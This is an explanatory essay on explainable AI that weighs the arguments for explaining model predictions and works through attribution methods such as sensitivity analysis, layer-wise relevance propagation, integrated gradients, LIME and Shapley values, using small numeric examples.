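# Explainable AI and the claim that trust, usability and expert verification require it

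## The case for explaining predictions, and the terms it uses

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research that develops methods for telling people what a model based its outputs on. These models mostly classify things, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, or estimate quantities, such as how likely a borrower is to repay a loan. Researchers hope that people who can see the basis of a prediction will be better able to check it and repair the model, and will trust the model as much as it deserves. Many also think explanations are necessary wherever a mistake could do serious harm.

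A trained model is a mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a code for each word in a text, and outputs numbers, such as a score for each label the model could attach. The output depends on the input and on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the function on many examples with known answers and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to those answers. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a rooster, for example, and whatever rule the model learns is spread across its weights.

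In a deep neural network the function is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple bend, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. A network with three layers computes

$$f(x) = W_3\,\sigma(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x))$$

where $x$ is the input, each $W$ is a table of weights and $\sigma$ is the bend. Without the bends, the stack would collapse into one weighted sum, and a reader could see the effect of each input from its weight. With them, the effect of one pixel depends on all the other pixels. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point to this "nested non-linear structure" as the reason why people regard such networks as black boxes. A black box in this sense need not be secret. Anyone with the file can inspect every weight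 and still have no idea why the network chose "rooster".

Samek and colleagues trained a network to sort newsgroup messages by topic, and it filed one under "sci.med", the group for medicine. An explanation method then scored each word in the message by how much it counted towards that label. "Sickness", "body" and "discomfort" scored positive, while "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle" scored negative because they are evidence for the newsgroup on space. These scores are called attributions. For a photograph, the method scores pixels instead of words and lays the scores over the picture as a heatmap; in the rooster example, the bright areas fall on the red comb and wattle. Both are post-hoc explanations, computed after the model has been trained. The alternative is a model that is readable by design, whose structure people can follow without a separate explanation method.

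### Four reasons to explain

Samek and colleagues plead for more interpretability and give four reasons, starting with verification. In many applications, they argue, nobody should trust a black box by default, and a human expert should be able to validate every far-reaching decision. They call models that medical experts can interpret and verify an "absolute necessity" in health care, and they cite a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, an error any doctor would catch. They also argue that somebody has to guarantee that a self-driving car relies on the right features, and that this requires explainable models.

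Samek and colleagues argue that explanations help developers improve a model, because developers must find its weaknesses before they can fix them, and this is harder with a black box. Two models can be equally accurate while using largely different features, so a developer cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. Explanations can also help people learn from the system. A model trained on millions of examples may pick up patterns that no person has noticed, and scientists want the laws of nature more than they want predictions, so Samek and colleagues conclude that only explainable models are useful in the sciences. Their last reason is compliance with the law. Courts will have to assign responsibility when a system errs, and someone refused a loan because of a bank's model may want to know why (they took new European rules to contain a "right to explanation").

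These claims differ in strength. The paper mostly says that understanding a system makes it easier to improve. For health care and science, it says that understanding is necessary. Evidence that explanations sometimes help developers would support the weaker claim about improvement, but not the stronger claims about health care and science.

Samek and colleagues also give a counterexample. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. It combined a network that proposed moves with another that estimated who would win. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where no expert expected one. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to the program five months earlier, said "It's not a human move". On a Google Arts & Culture page, he adds that AlphaGo calculated the chance of a player choosing it as one in ten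 thousand. That figure is about all that could be learned from the program's numbers, and it doesn't explain why AlphaGo chose the move. AlphaGo won the game, and Samek and colleagues write that its black-box character "did not matter" in this case.

Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the need for explanation depends on the stakes. They say it is not a key requirement for phone cameras or translation services, as long as performance is good enough, because the failures are "rather unspectacular". A lost game of Go surely belongs in the same group. Go also differs from medicine because its results are quick and clear. The rules settle who has won. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, the program beat Fan Hui 5–0 and Lee Sedol 4–1, and anyone could judge that record without understanding a single move. The record also showed that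 the program could lose, since Lee won the fourth game with an equally improbable move of his own. A hospital may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, and the treatment it gives in the meantime can change the outcome.

The Go match bears on learning from the system as well. Samek and colleagues supposed that professional players had "certainly" taken up AlphaGo's strategies by 2017. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, checked, using 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. For each move they had Leela Zero, a strong open-source Go program, name the move it would have played, and computed

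$$\Delta = V(\text{position after the program's move}) - V(\text{position after the player's move})$$

where $V$ is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. The average gap was about 3.5 percentage points. After AlphaGo's victory it barely shrank. It fell clearly only after October 2017, when Leela Zero and similar programs came out and players could see the estimated chances for each candidate move and the continuation the program had in mind. The gain came in the first 50 moves of a game, and players who were away on military service, without access to the programs, showed none.

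Shin and colleagues take this as evidence for explainability. It is evidence that professionals learned little from seeing moves alone, which supports Samek and colleagues' third reason. But Leela Zero's display was not an explanation in the XAI sense, because it didn't show players which stones had driven the estimate. The program also let players practise with any position as often as they liked, and the study cannot separate the value of that practice from the value of seeing the program's plans.

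### Interpretation is not yet explanation

Earth scientists, who use machine learning on satellite images and climate records, took up the case a few years later. *Towards a Collective Agenda on AI for Earth Science Data Analysis* (Tuia, Roscher and colleagues, 2021) is a position paper that proposes six research directions and reports no experiment. One direction is explainability. The others are reasoning about space and time, using unconventional data such as social media posts, systems that answer questions about images, networks that respect the laws of physics, and discovering causes. Tuia and colleagues worry about "blind faith in data science" and say they want to draw younger researchers to harder problems.

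Its most useful contribution to the present question is a distinction between three levels.

- **Transparency** means that people can access a model's components and, ideally, say why its designers chose them. A neural network is transparent in the narrow sense that one could write out all its equations, though their complexity puts them beyond its users.
- **Interpretability** means presenting what happens inside the model in a form that people can take in. Tuia and colleagues rank the forms by power, from regions of an image through named concepts to readable text.
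- **Explainability** comes only when somebody combines the interpretation with domain knowledge to work out why the model reached its decision.

The same interpretation can therefore lead to different explanations in different fields. Suppose a heatmap over a satellite image highlights a strip along a river. A botanist may think the model has detected a type of vegetation, while a hydrologist may think it has detected wet soil, and the heatmap is equally compatible with both explanations.

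Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a survey of open problems that Samek co-wrote. In their example, a model labels a photograph of a 20-year-old "young adult", and the heatmap highlights the teeth. The heatmap shows where the relevant information lies, but the viewer has to work out whether the teeth's whiteness or the smile mattered. Longo and colleagues also warn that researchers have never agreed on the field's vocabulary. Samek and colleagues, for example, use "interpretable" and "explainable" almost interchangeably, so what they call an explanation is often, on Tuia and colleagues' scale, an interpretation that still needs an expert.

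### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The terms for what explanation should achieve also need careful definition. For a driver using a satnav, trust is the belief that the device will find good routes, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Trustworthiness is how good the routes actually are, regardless of what the driver believes. Reliance is whether the driver follows them. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, such as following a route to a closed bridge. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, such as ignoring a correct detour.

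Lee and See (2004) distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) urges XAI researchers to keep this distinction because behaviour can be observed directly and attitudes cannot. People can rely on a system without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. A driver lost in a strange city, for example, may follow a satnav they don't believe in because they have no map. Reliance can also succeed without good judgement, since a driver who always follows the satnav will do well if most of its routes are good, even if they never tell the good routes from the bad. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat this ability as central. They consider reliance appropriate when people can distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference, and they conclude that trust questionnaires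 do not show whether people do this.

More trust is not always better. Trust leads to misuse when it exceeds a model's trustworthiness, and to disuse when it falls short. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted when it results from trustworthiness, and proposes testing this by asking whether people's trust would change if the model were made better or worse. A driver who trusts a satnav because of its pleasant voice would fail this test, because the voice stays the same when the maps go out of date.

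### The argument in five steps

Neither Samek and colleagues nor Tuia and colleagues set out their reasoning as a numbered argument, but the route from a heatmap to deserved trust has to run roughly like this:

1. The explanation correctly reports what drove the prediction.
2. Its reader understands it.
3. An expert uses it to spot faults in the model.
4. Somebody corrects those faults.
5. People come to trust the model where it deserves trust.

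Tuia and colleagues make most of these steps in one phrase. The table summarising their six directions describes the models they hope for in ten years as "more understandable, and therefore more reliable and trustworthy". The "therefore" is weak because understanding a model doesn't change it. The model becomes more reliable only if the understanding reveals a fault and someone fixes it. The whole argument is also less likely to hold than any single step. If each of the five steps held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together about 33% of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Even if every step always held, that would show that explanation works, but not that people need it. They need it only if there is no other way to earn deserved trust, and AlphaGo's record looks like another way.

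The steps can fail separately because each depends on something different. Whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly shows what drove the output, depends on the method that computed it. Samek and colleagues ran two methods on the same photograph of a volcano. One marked the shape of the mountain, and the other gave high scores to patches of empty sky. The first explanation is more plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person, but it would look just as right if the network had used something else, so they also tested both methods against the network itself. Understanding depends on the reader and the material. In the teeth example, a careful viewer fails to understand even a perfectly faithful heatmap. Longo and colleagues expect more trouble with sensor readings or biological sequences, where a highlighted stretch may mean nothing to the reader.

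To spot a model's fault, an expert must know more than the model about the point in question. Experts can miss a fault by reading an explanation as confirmation of what they already believe, a risk that Tuia and colleagues acknowledge. They can also see a fault where there is none. If AlphaGo had needed an expert's approval for each move, it would probably never have played move 37. Samek and colleagues give both verification and learning from the system as reasons for explaining predictions, but the two conflict here, because an expert who rejects whatever looks wrong will also reject the system's discoveries. There is also little evidence on how well experts perform. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

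Correcting a model depends on engineering and on who has access to it. A doctor may notice that a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, but can seldom retrain the model. A developer with access may lack the data to retrain it, or may remove one shortcut only for the model to learn to rely on another.

Finally, an explanation can raise trust even when the person receiving it cannot use it to verify anything. Samek and Müller say that a patient with no medical knowledge will usually feel better after receiving an explanation, and they count this in favour of explanation. But if trust has to be warranted, this reassurance is a danger, because an explanation of a bad model would reassure the patient just as much. A faithful explanation of a bad model ought to make people trust it less. *Who to Trust, How and Why*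 (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found that many of them assumed that explainability would "build trust". The papers rarely discussed whether the explanations were accurate.

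## Tracing a prediction back through a neural network

The two volcano heatmaps came from sensitivity analysis, which scored patches of sky highly, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which marked the mountain. Both methods start at the network's output and work back to the pixels, and both need access to the weights. They measure different things, although Samek and colleagues present them as competing ways to explain a prediction. A user who doesn't know which method produced a heatmap can easily misread it.

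### Sensitivity analysis

Let $f(x)$ be the score that the network gives to a label. Sensitivity analysis gives input $i$ the score

$$R_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

which is how fast $f$ changes when someone nudges $x_i$ and leaves the other inputs alone. It is cheap, because training relies on the same kind of derivative and any deep-learning software can compute it for every pixel in one backward pass.

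In the rooster photograph, yellow flowers cover part of the bird. Sensitivity analysis scores the flowers highly because changing their pixels in the right way would show more of the rooster and probably raise the network's "rooster" score, even though flowers are not evidence of a rooster. The method measures what would change the network's score, but somebody who asks why the network chose "rooster" wants to know what produced that score. Sensitivity analysis also takes the absolute value, which loses the sign. In the newsgroup message, both sensitivity analysis and LRP picked out "sickness" and "discomfort", but only LRP showed that "Shuttle" counted against the medical label.

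Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same distinction with two investments. Suppose an investor's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The next dollar should go into the second, but the first produced \$105,000 of the final \$115,000. The investments therefore rank in opposite orders depending on whether we measure the return on an additional dollar or the contribution to the total, and both rankings are correct.

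### Sharing out the score

LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides up $f(x)$ itself:

1. Run the network on the input and store the value of every unit.
2. Give the output unit for the chosen label a "relevance" equal to its score, and all other outputs zero.
3. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, which is its value $x_j$ times the connecting weight $w_{jk}$.
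4. Add up the shares that each unit receives, and repeat step 3 one layer further down until the relevance reaches the inputs.

As a formula, unit $j$ receives

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

from the units $k$ in the layer above. Each unit passes on exactly what it received, so the total stays the same in every layer and the input scores add up to $f(x)$. Samek and colleagues call this relevance conservation. In real networks it is only approximate, because most units also add a constant to their sum, called a bias, and the bias takes a share.

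A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. It has two hidden units and no biases:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(4x_1 - 0.5x_2), \qquad f = h_1 + 0.5h_2$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 6$, the hidden units are 7 and 1, and the output is 7.5.

Sensitivity analysis measures how fast $f$ changes as each input changes. A small increase in $x_1$ raises $h_1$ by the same amount and $h_2$ by four times as much, so $f$ rises at a rate of $1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3$. For $x_2$ the rate is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, so the analysis ranks $x_1$ first.

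LRP begins with the output of 7.5, of which $h_1$ contributed 7 and $h_2$ contributed 0.5. The 7 splits into 1 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. The value of $h_2$ was 4 from $x_1$ minus 3 from $x_2$, so its relevance of 0.5 splits into 2 and −1.5. The totals are $1 + 2 = 3$ for $x_1$ and $6 - 1.5 = 4.5$ for $x_2$, which add up to 7.5. Although the output is less sensitive to $x_2$, it now ranks first because its value is much larger.

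### When LRP is just gradient times input

The LRP scores here are equal to each derivative multiplied by its input: $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $0.75 \times 6 = 4.5$. This is no coincidence. Suppose that the relevance of each hidden unit is its value times the derivative of $f$ with respect to it, as is true of 7 and 0.5 above. For an active unit, the denominator in the LRP rule is the unit's own value, so it cancels:

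$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{h_k}\, h_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_k} = x_j \sum_k w_{jk} \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_k} = x_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

Inactive units drop out of both sides. The same step then works for each earlier layer, back to the inputs. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives this proof. It requires ReLU units, biases that are assigned their share, and the basic rule in every layer. The proof fails for a sigmoid, a smoother function that outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. The ratio of output to input then becomes enormous near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP concentrated its scores on a few inputs and gave no meaningful result.

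The result is awkward for LRP because, in a very common kind of network, its backward pass does no more than multiply a derivative by the input. The method's developers reply that nobody should use the basic rule throughout a network. Samek, Arras and colleagues write in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the rule gives noisy heatmaps in deep networks, whose derivatives vary erratically, and that it should be used only in the top layers. Any advantage LRP has over gradient times input therefore depends on its other rules.

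### The epsilon and alpha-beta rules

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Adding $\epsilon$ to the denominator prevents division by zero, and in practice $\epsilon$ takes the sign of the sum it is added to. A larger $\epsilon$ also absorbs relevance, mostly from units that are barely active or whose inputs nearly cancel out. With $\epsilon = 1$ for the two hidden units above, $h_1$ loses an eighth of its relevance and $h_2$ loses half.

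The alpha-beta rule handles supporting and opposing contributions separately:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{(x_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'} (x_{j'} w_{j'k})^+} - \beta\, \frac{(x_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_{j'} (x_{j'} w_{j'k})^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Here $(\cdot)^+$ keeps only positive contributions and $(\cdot)^-$ only negative ones. For a unit that has both kinds, each fraction adds up to 1 over the inputs, so the condition $\alpha - \beta = 1$ keeps the total constant. Many users set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which ignores negative contributions. In the example, $x_1$ then receives all of $h_2$'s 0.5, and the final scores are 1.5 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. $x_2$ now counts four times as much as $x_1$, compared with one and a half times under the basic rule, although the network and the input are the same.

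The link to Taylor decomposition explains where the difference comes from. A Taylor expansion approximates a function around a reference point $\tilde{x}$:

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})$$

If $f(\tilde{x})$ is zero, the terms of the sum add up to roughly $f(x)$, and each term is one input's contribution relative to the reference point. This works badly for a whole deep network, because the function is too nonlinear and good reference points are hard to find. "Deep Taylor decomposition" instead expands one unit at a time. An active ReLU unit is linear, so the expansion is exact, and different reference points give different LRP rules.

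When the input (1, 6) is compared with (0, 0), $x_1$ contributes 4 to $h_2$ and $x_2$ contributes −3, which is the basic rule. When it is compared with (0.75, 6), the point where $h_2$ falls to zero if only $x_1$ decreases, $x_1$ gets all the credit because $x_2$ is the same at both points. This is the rule with $\alpha = 1$. Choosing a rule means choosing what to compare the input with, and the weights don't determine which comparison is right. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) generalizes this. Of all the ways to send relevance backwards while conserving the total, LRP uses the one closest to a reference flow, and each rule corresponds to a different reference.

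Samek, Arras and colleagues use the epsilon rule in the top layers and $\alpha = 1$ in the convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of the image. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) advises anyone who publishes an LRP heatmap to state the rules and parameters used to produce it.

The choice also affected the scores for a small network that Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, they compared seven methods at 500 points. Signed sensitivity scores had almost no correlation with those from gradient times input and LRP (between −0.08 and 0.02). Gradient times input correlated at 0.95 with LRP under the epsilon rule, but at only 0.68 with a version of LRP that used $\alpha = 1$ in a single layer. Higgs and colleagues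 think that ignoring opposing contributions suits classification better than forecasting, because weather is a balance of opposing processes.

### Integrated gradients

Gradient times input can miss an input's effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so sensitivity analysis and gradient times input both give $x$ a score of 0, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Basic LRP also gives $x$ a score of 0, because it assigns all the relevance to the biases.

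Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives $x$ the full score of 1. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 derivatives, and the baseline for images is often all black. Unlike LRP, the method gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function.

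For the two-input network, integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same scores as basic LRP. Shrinking the input towards zero never switches a unit on or off in a ReLU network without biases, so the derivative is the same along the whole line. A baseline of (0, 6) gives quite different scores. Since $x_2$ doesn't change, its score is 0, and $x_1$ scores 1.5, the difference between the network's output of 7.5 for the input and its output of 6 at the baseline.

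| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 3 | 0.75 | – |
| LRP, $\epsilon = 0$ (gradient times input) | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| LRP, $\epsilon = 1$ for the hidden units | 1.875 | 4.5 | 6.375 |
| LRP, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 6) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

All of these rows are correct. Samek and colleagues preferred LRP to sensitivity analysis partly because the network's score fell faster when they scrambled the pixels that LRP ranked highest, but the rows mean different things whatever the result of such a test.

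### LRP for transformers

The rules so far assume that a unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, don't work like that. Their attention layers let each token (a word or part of a word) collect information from the others:

$$O = \sum_i A_i V_i$$

where $V_i$ is the information from token $i$ and $A_i$ is how much attention it gets. Both factors depend on the input. Gradient times input goes wrong here because it counts every product twice. For $f = xy$ with $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, it gives 6 to each factor, 12 in total, although the output is only 6. A function called softmax adds a further complication: it turns raw scores into attention weights that add up to 1, so raising one weight lowers the others.

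*XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposed treating the attention weights as constants, so that all relevance flows through the $V_i$. This conserves relevance better but cannot explain why the network attended to one token rather than another. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) trace relevance through both the attention weights and the $V_i$. They split the relevance of each product evenly between its two factors, which gives 3 and 3 in the example above, and derive a rule for softmax from a Taylor expansion. When all its inputs are zero, softmax still gives equal, nonzero weights. These nonzero weights act like a bias and absorb some of the relevance.

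Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues tested AttnLRP on the language model Mixtral 8x7b, which answered questions about a text. In 96% of the questions it got right, the token with the highest AttnLRP score was inside the correct answer, compared with 50% when they held attention constant. With another model, Flan-T5-XL, the difference was smaller, at 94% compared with 91%. These figures measure only whether an explanation is plausible, because a model may also draw on words outside the answer, as the researchers acknowledge.

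*HiLRP* (2026), which deals with transformers for images, measured how much relevance remains when it is traced back to the input. AttnLRP kept 29% of it, and the version with constant attention kept 82%. AttnLRP located objects better on one of the models, but *HiLRP* uses constant attention by default because a heatmap that has lost most of the score no longer shows how the score is divided across the input. *Revisiting LRP* found that earlier versions also lost relevance by ignoring positional encoding, the part of the input that marks the order of the tokens.

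In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted LRP to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids most of the work of adapting LRP to each architecture by running it on the list of elementary operations that deep-learning software already records.

LRP is also used in research for purposes other than explaining single predictions. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) averages LRP scores over many inputs to estimate which variables drive which others in a time series. It uses these averages in place of the average squared derivative, a measure of sensitivity. This is risky because LRP and sensitivity can rank inputs in opposite orders, as they did in the two-input network. The substitution is safer when all variables vary on the same scale.

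### What the heatmap leaves out

As in the teeth example, a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not how the model used it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with a photograph of a woodpecker. The heatmap marked the head, but heatmaps for other birds nearly always mark the head or upper body too.

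Heatmaps also give each input only one number, which isn't enough to describe how inputs work together. In the product $xy$ above, each factor gets 3, but setting either one to zero would reduce the product from 6 to 0. Ancona and colleagues proved that no method they studied can predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs, unless the model behaves linearly.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) recovers some of the missing information by running the LRP backward pass but letting relevance through only at chosen units inside the network. In the two-input example, letting it through only at $h_2$ gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of −1.5. The ordinary score of 4.5 for $x_2$ does not show that this input lowered the output through $h_2$ and raised it through the other unit.

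In an image network, the chosen units are usually a channel, a set of units that respond to the same pattern anywhere in the picture. CRP draws a separate heatmap for each channel. To find out what a channel responds to, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues collect the images in which it received the most relevance and look at what those images have in common. For the woodpecker, they named channels "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots", and found that the dotted plumage mattered most. The names are their own judgement, so a person still has to interpret the pictures, though with much more information.

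The same approach works inside language models. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues gave Phi-1.5, a small language model, the words "The ice bear lives in the", and it continued with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, they traced this to a unit that responds to text about the cold. When they switched that unit off and strongly amplified one that responds to sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This is better evidence than a picture, because they changed the model and observed the result. But they made both changes at once, and amplifying the second unit alone might have changed the answer, so the experiment doesn't establish that "Arctic" depended on the first.

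Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues also tested CRP on non-experts. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a black border around the picture, and asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction. With CRP, participants recognised the border's influence in 89% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 73%. With Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, the figures were 75% and 53%. With integrated gradients they were 54% and 50%, no better than chance, yet this group was the most confident in its answers. Participants rated the heatmaps from integrated gradients and LRP as the clearest, and CRP as the least clear. All of them knew which fault to look for, so the study doesn't show whether CRP would help people find an unsuspected fault.

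## Explaining a model by querying it from outside

LRP and integrated gradients need access to a network's weights. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, or an auditor who checks a bank's credit model, can often only submit inputs and read the outputs. Some explanation methods need only those inputs and outputs, so they also work on models without useful derivatives, such as a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Tuia and colleagues cite one of these methods, LIME, as a reason why interpretation does not strictly require a transparent model.

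### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A curve looks almost straight if one zooms in far enough. In the same way, a complicated model may behave almost like a weighted sum near one particular input, and people can read a weighted sum. LIME finds one as follows:

1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
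2. Make many altered versions by removing pieces at random (deleting words, or painting patches grey).
3. Run the model on every version and record the outputs.
4. Give each version a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few pieces to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Christoph Molnar's chapter *LIME*, from an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, applies this to a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". A decision tree gave it a 99% probability of being spam. Four of the altered versions were:

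| Altered comment | Probability of spam | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The weight here is the share of the original words that remain. LIME gave "channel!" a large positive coefficient because the probability drops whenever that word is missing. It gave "visit" a coefficient of zero.

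Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $f$ is the model under study, $x$ the original input, $z$ an altered version, and $z'$ the same version written as a list of ones and zeros (piece kept, piece removed). The sum is the local error, meaning how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on versions close to $x$. $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any $g$ that uses more than $K$ pieces, which simply caps the length of the explanation. $D$ measures distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as versions get further from the original.

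Ribeiro and colleagues point out two cases in which this must fail. First, if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, greying out patches can never reveal that. Second, the model may be so irregular, even close to $x$, that no weighted sum imitates it. LIME's users can at least detect the second problem by measuring how well $g$ fits the recorded outputs.

### How the neighbourhood changes the answer

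A harder problem is deciding what counts as close. Suppose we want to explain the output of a one-input model, $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$, at $x = 0$. The best-fitting straight line between −1 and 1, with all points weighted equally, has a slope of −2.4. Between −3 and 3, the slope is +2.4. Whether raising $x$ appears to lower or raise the output therefore depends on the range we choose.

Narrowing the range brings the fitted slope closer to the true slope at zero, which is −3, but in the limit it just gives the derivative, and the explanation then has the drawbacks of sensitivity analysis. A very narrow range can also leave nothing to fit. *s-LIME* (2022) applied LIME to a random forest that classified wines, and with a kernel width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero. For tables of data, LIME's Python software sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and Molnar can find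 no reason for the 0.75. He calls the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with LIME and can only advise trying several widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense. That is risky because a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model.

The sensitivity also appears with realistic data. When *Regional Explanations* (2026) used LIME on a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 variables each, slight changes to the width could change the coefficients considerably.

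Sampling causes further problems. For tables, the software draws its altered versions around the average of the training data, not around the person whose prediction needs explaining. It also draws each column separately, so some of the resulting people could not exist. The draws are random, so two runs can give different explanations. More draws fix this but not the other problems. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compared LIME with two newer methods that also produce short weighted sums. LIME's error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times as large as theirs at every width tested, and it did worse with 100,000 samples than they did with 100. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the variants that researchers have built to deal with such problems, which are now so numerous that it is hard to choose among them.

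### Shapley values

A different approach starts from the game theory problem of how to divide a profit fairly among employees who earned it together, when each person's contribution depends on who else was working. Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. When the approach is used to explain a prediction, the employees are the features (input variables such as income or age) and the profit is the model's output.

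Suppose a model predicts 10 when no feature is known, 14 when only feature 1 is known, 12 when only feature 2 is known, and 20 when both are known. If we reveal feature 1 first, it adds 4 and feature 2 then adds 6. If we reveal feature 2 first, it adds 2 and feature 1 then adds 8. Averaging over both orders gives feature 1 a score of 6 and feature 2 a score of 4. The scores sum to 10, the difference between the prediction with both features known and the prediction with neither known.

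With $d$ features, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

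Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this formula. They considered all explanations in which the prediction is a starting value plus one score per feature, a form that LIME and LRP share. They showed that, among these, only Shapley values have three properties together: the starting value and scores add up to the prediction; a missing feature scores zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall.

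The theorem proves that there is one correct division once somebody has fixed $v$. It is often read as proof that SHAP gives the one correct explanation, but it doesn't determine what a prediction with an "unknown" feature should mean. Other researchers have also proved limits on what anyone can learn about a model's behaviour from the scores.

### Computing SHAP scores

Every feature can be in $S$ or out of it, so $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. Each subset usually needs many runs of the model, because the software averages over different values for the missing features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features, far fewer than the thousands of pixels in a small photograph.

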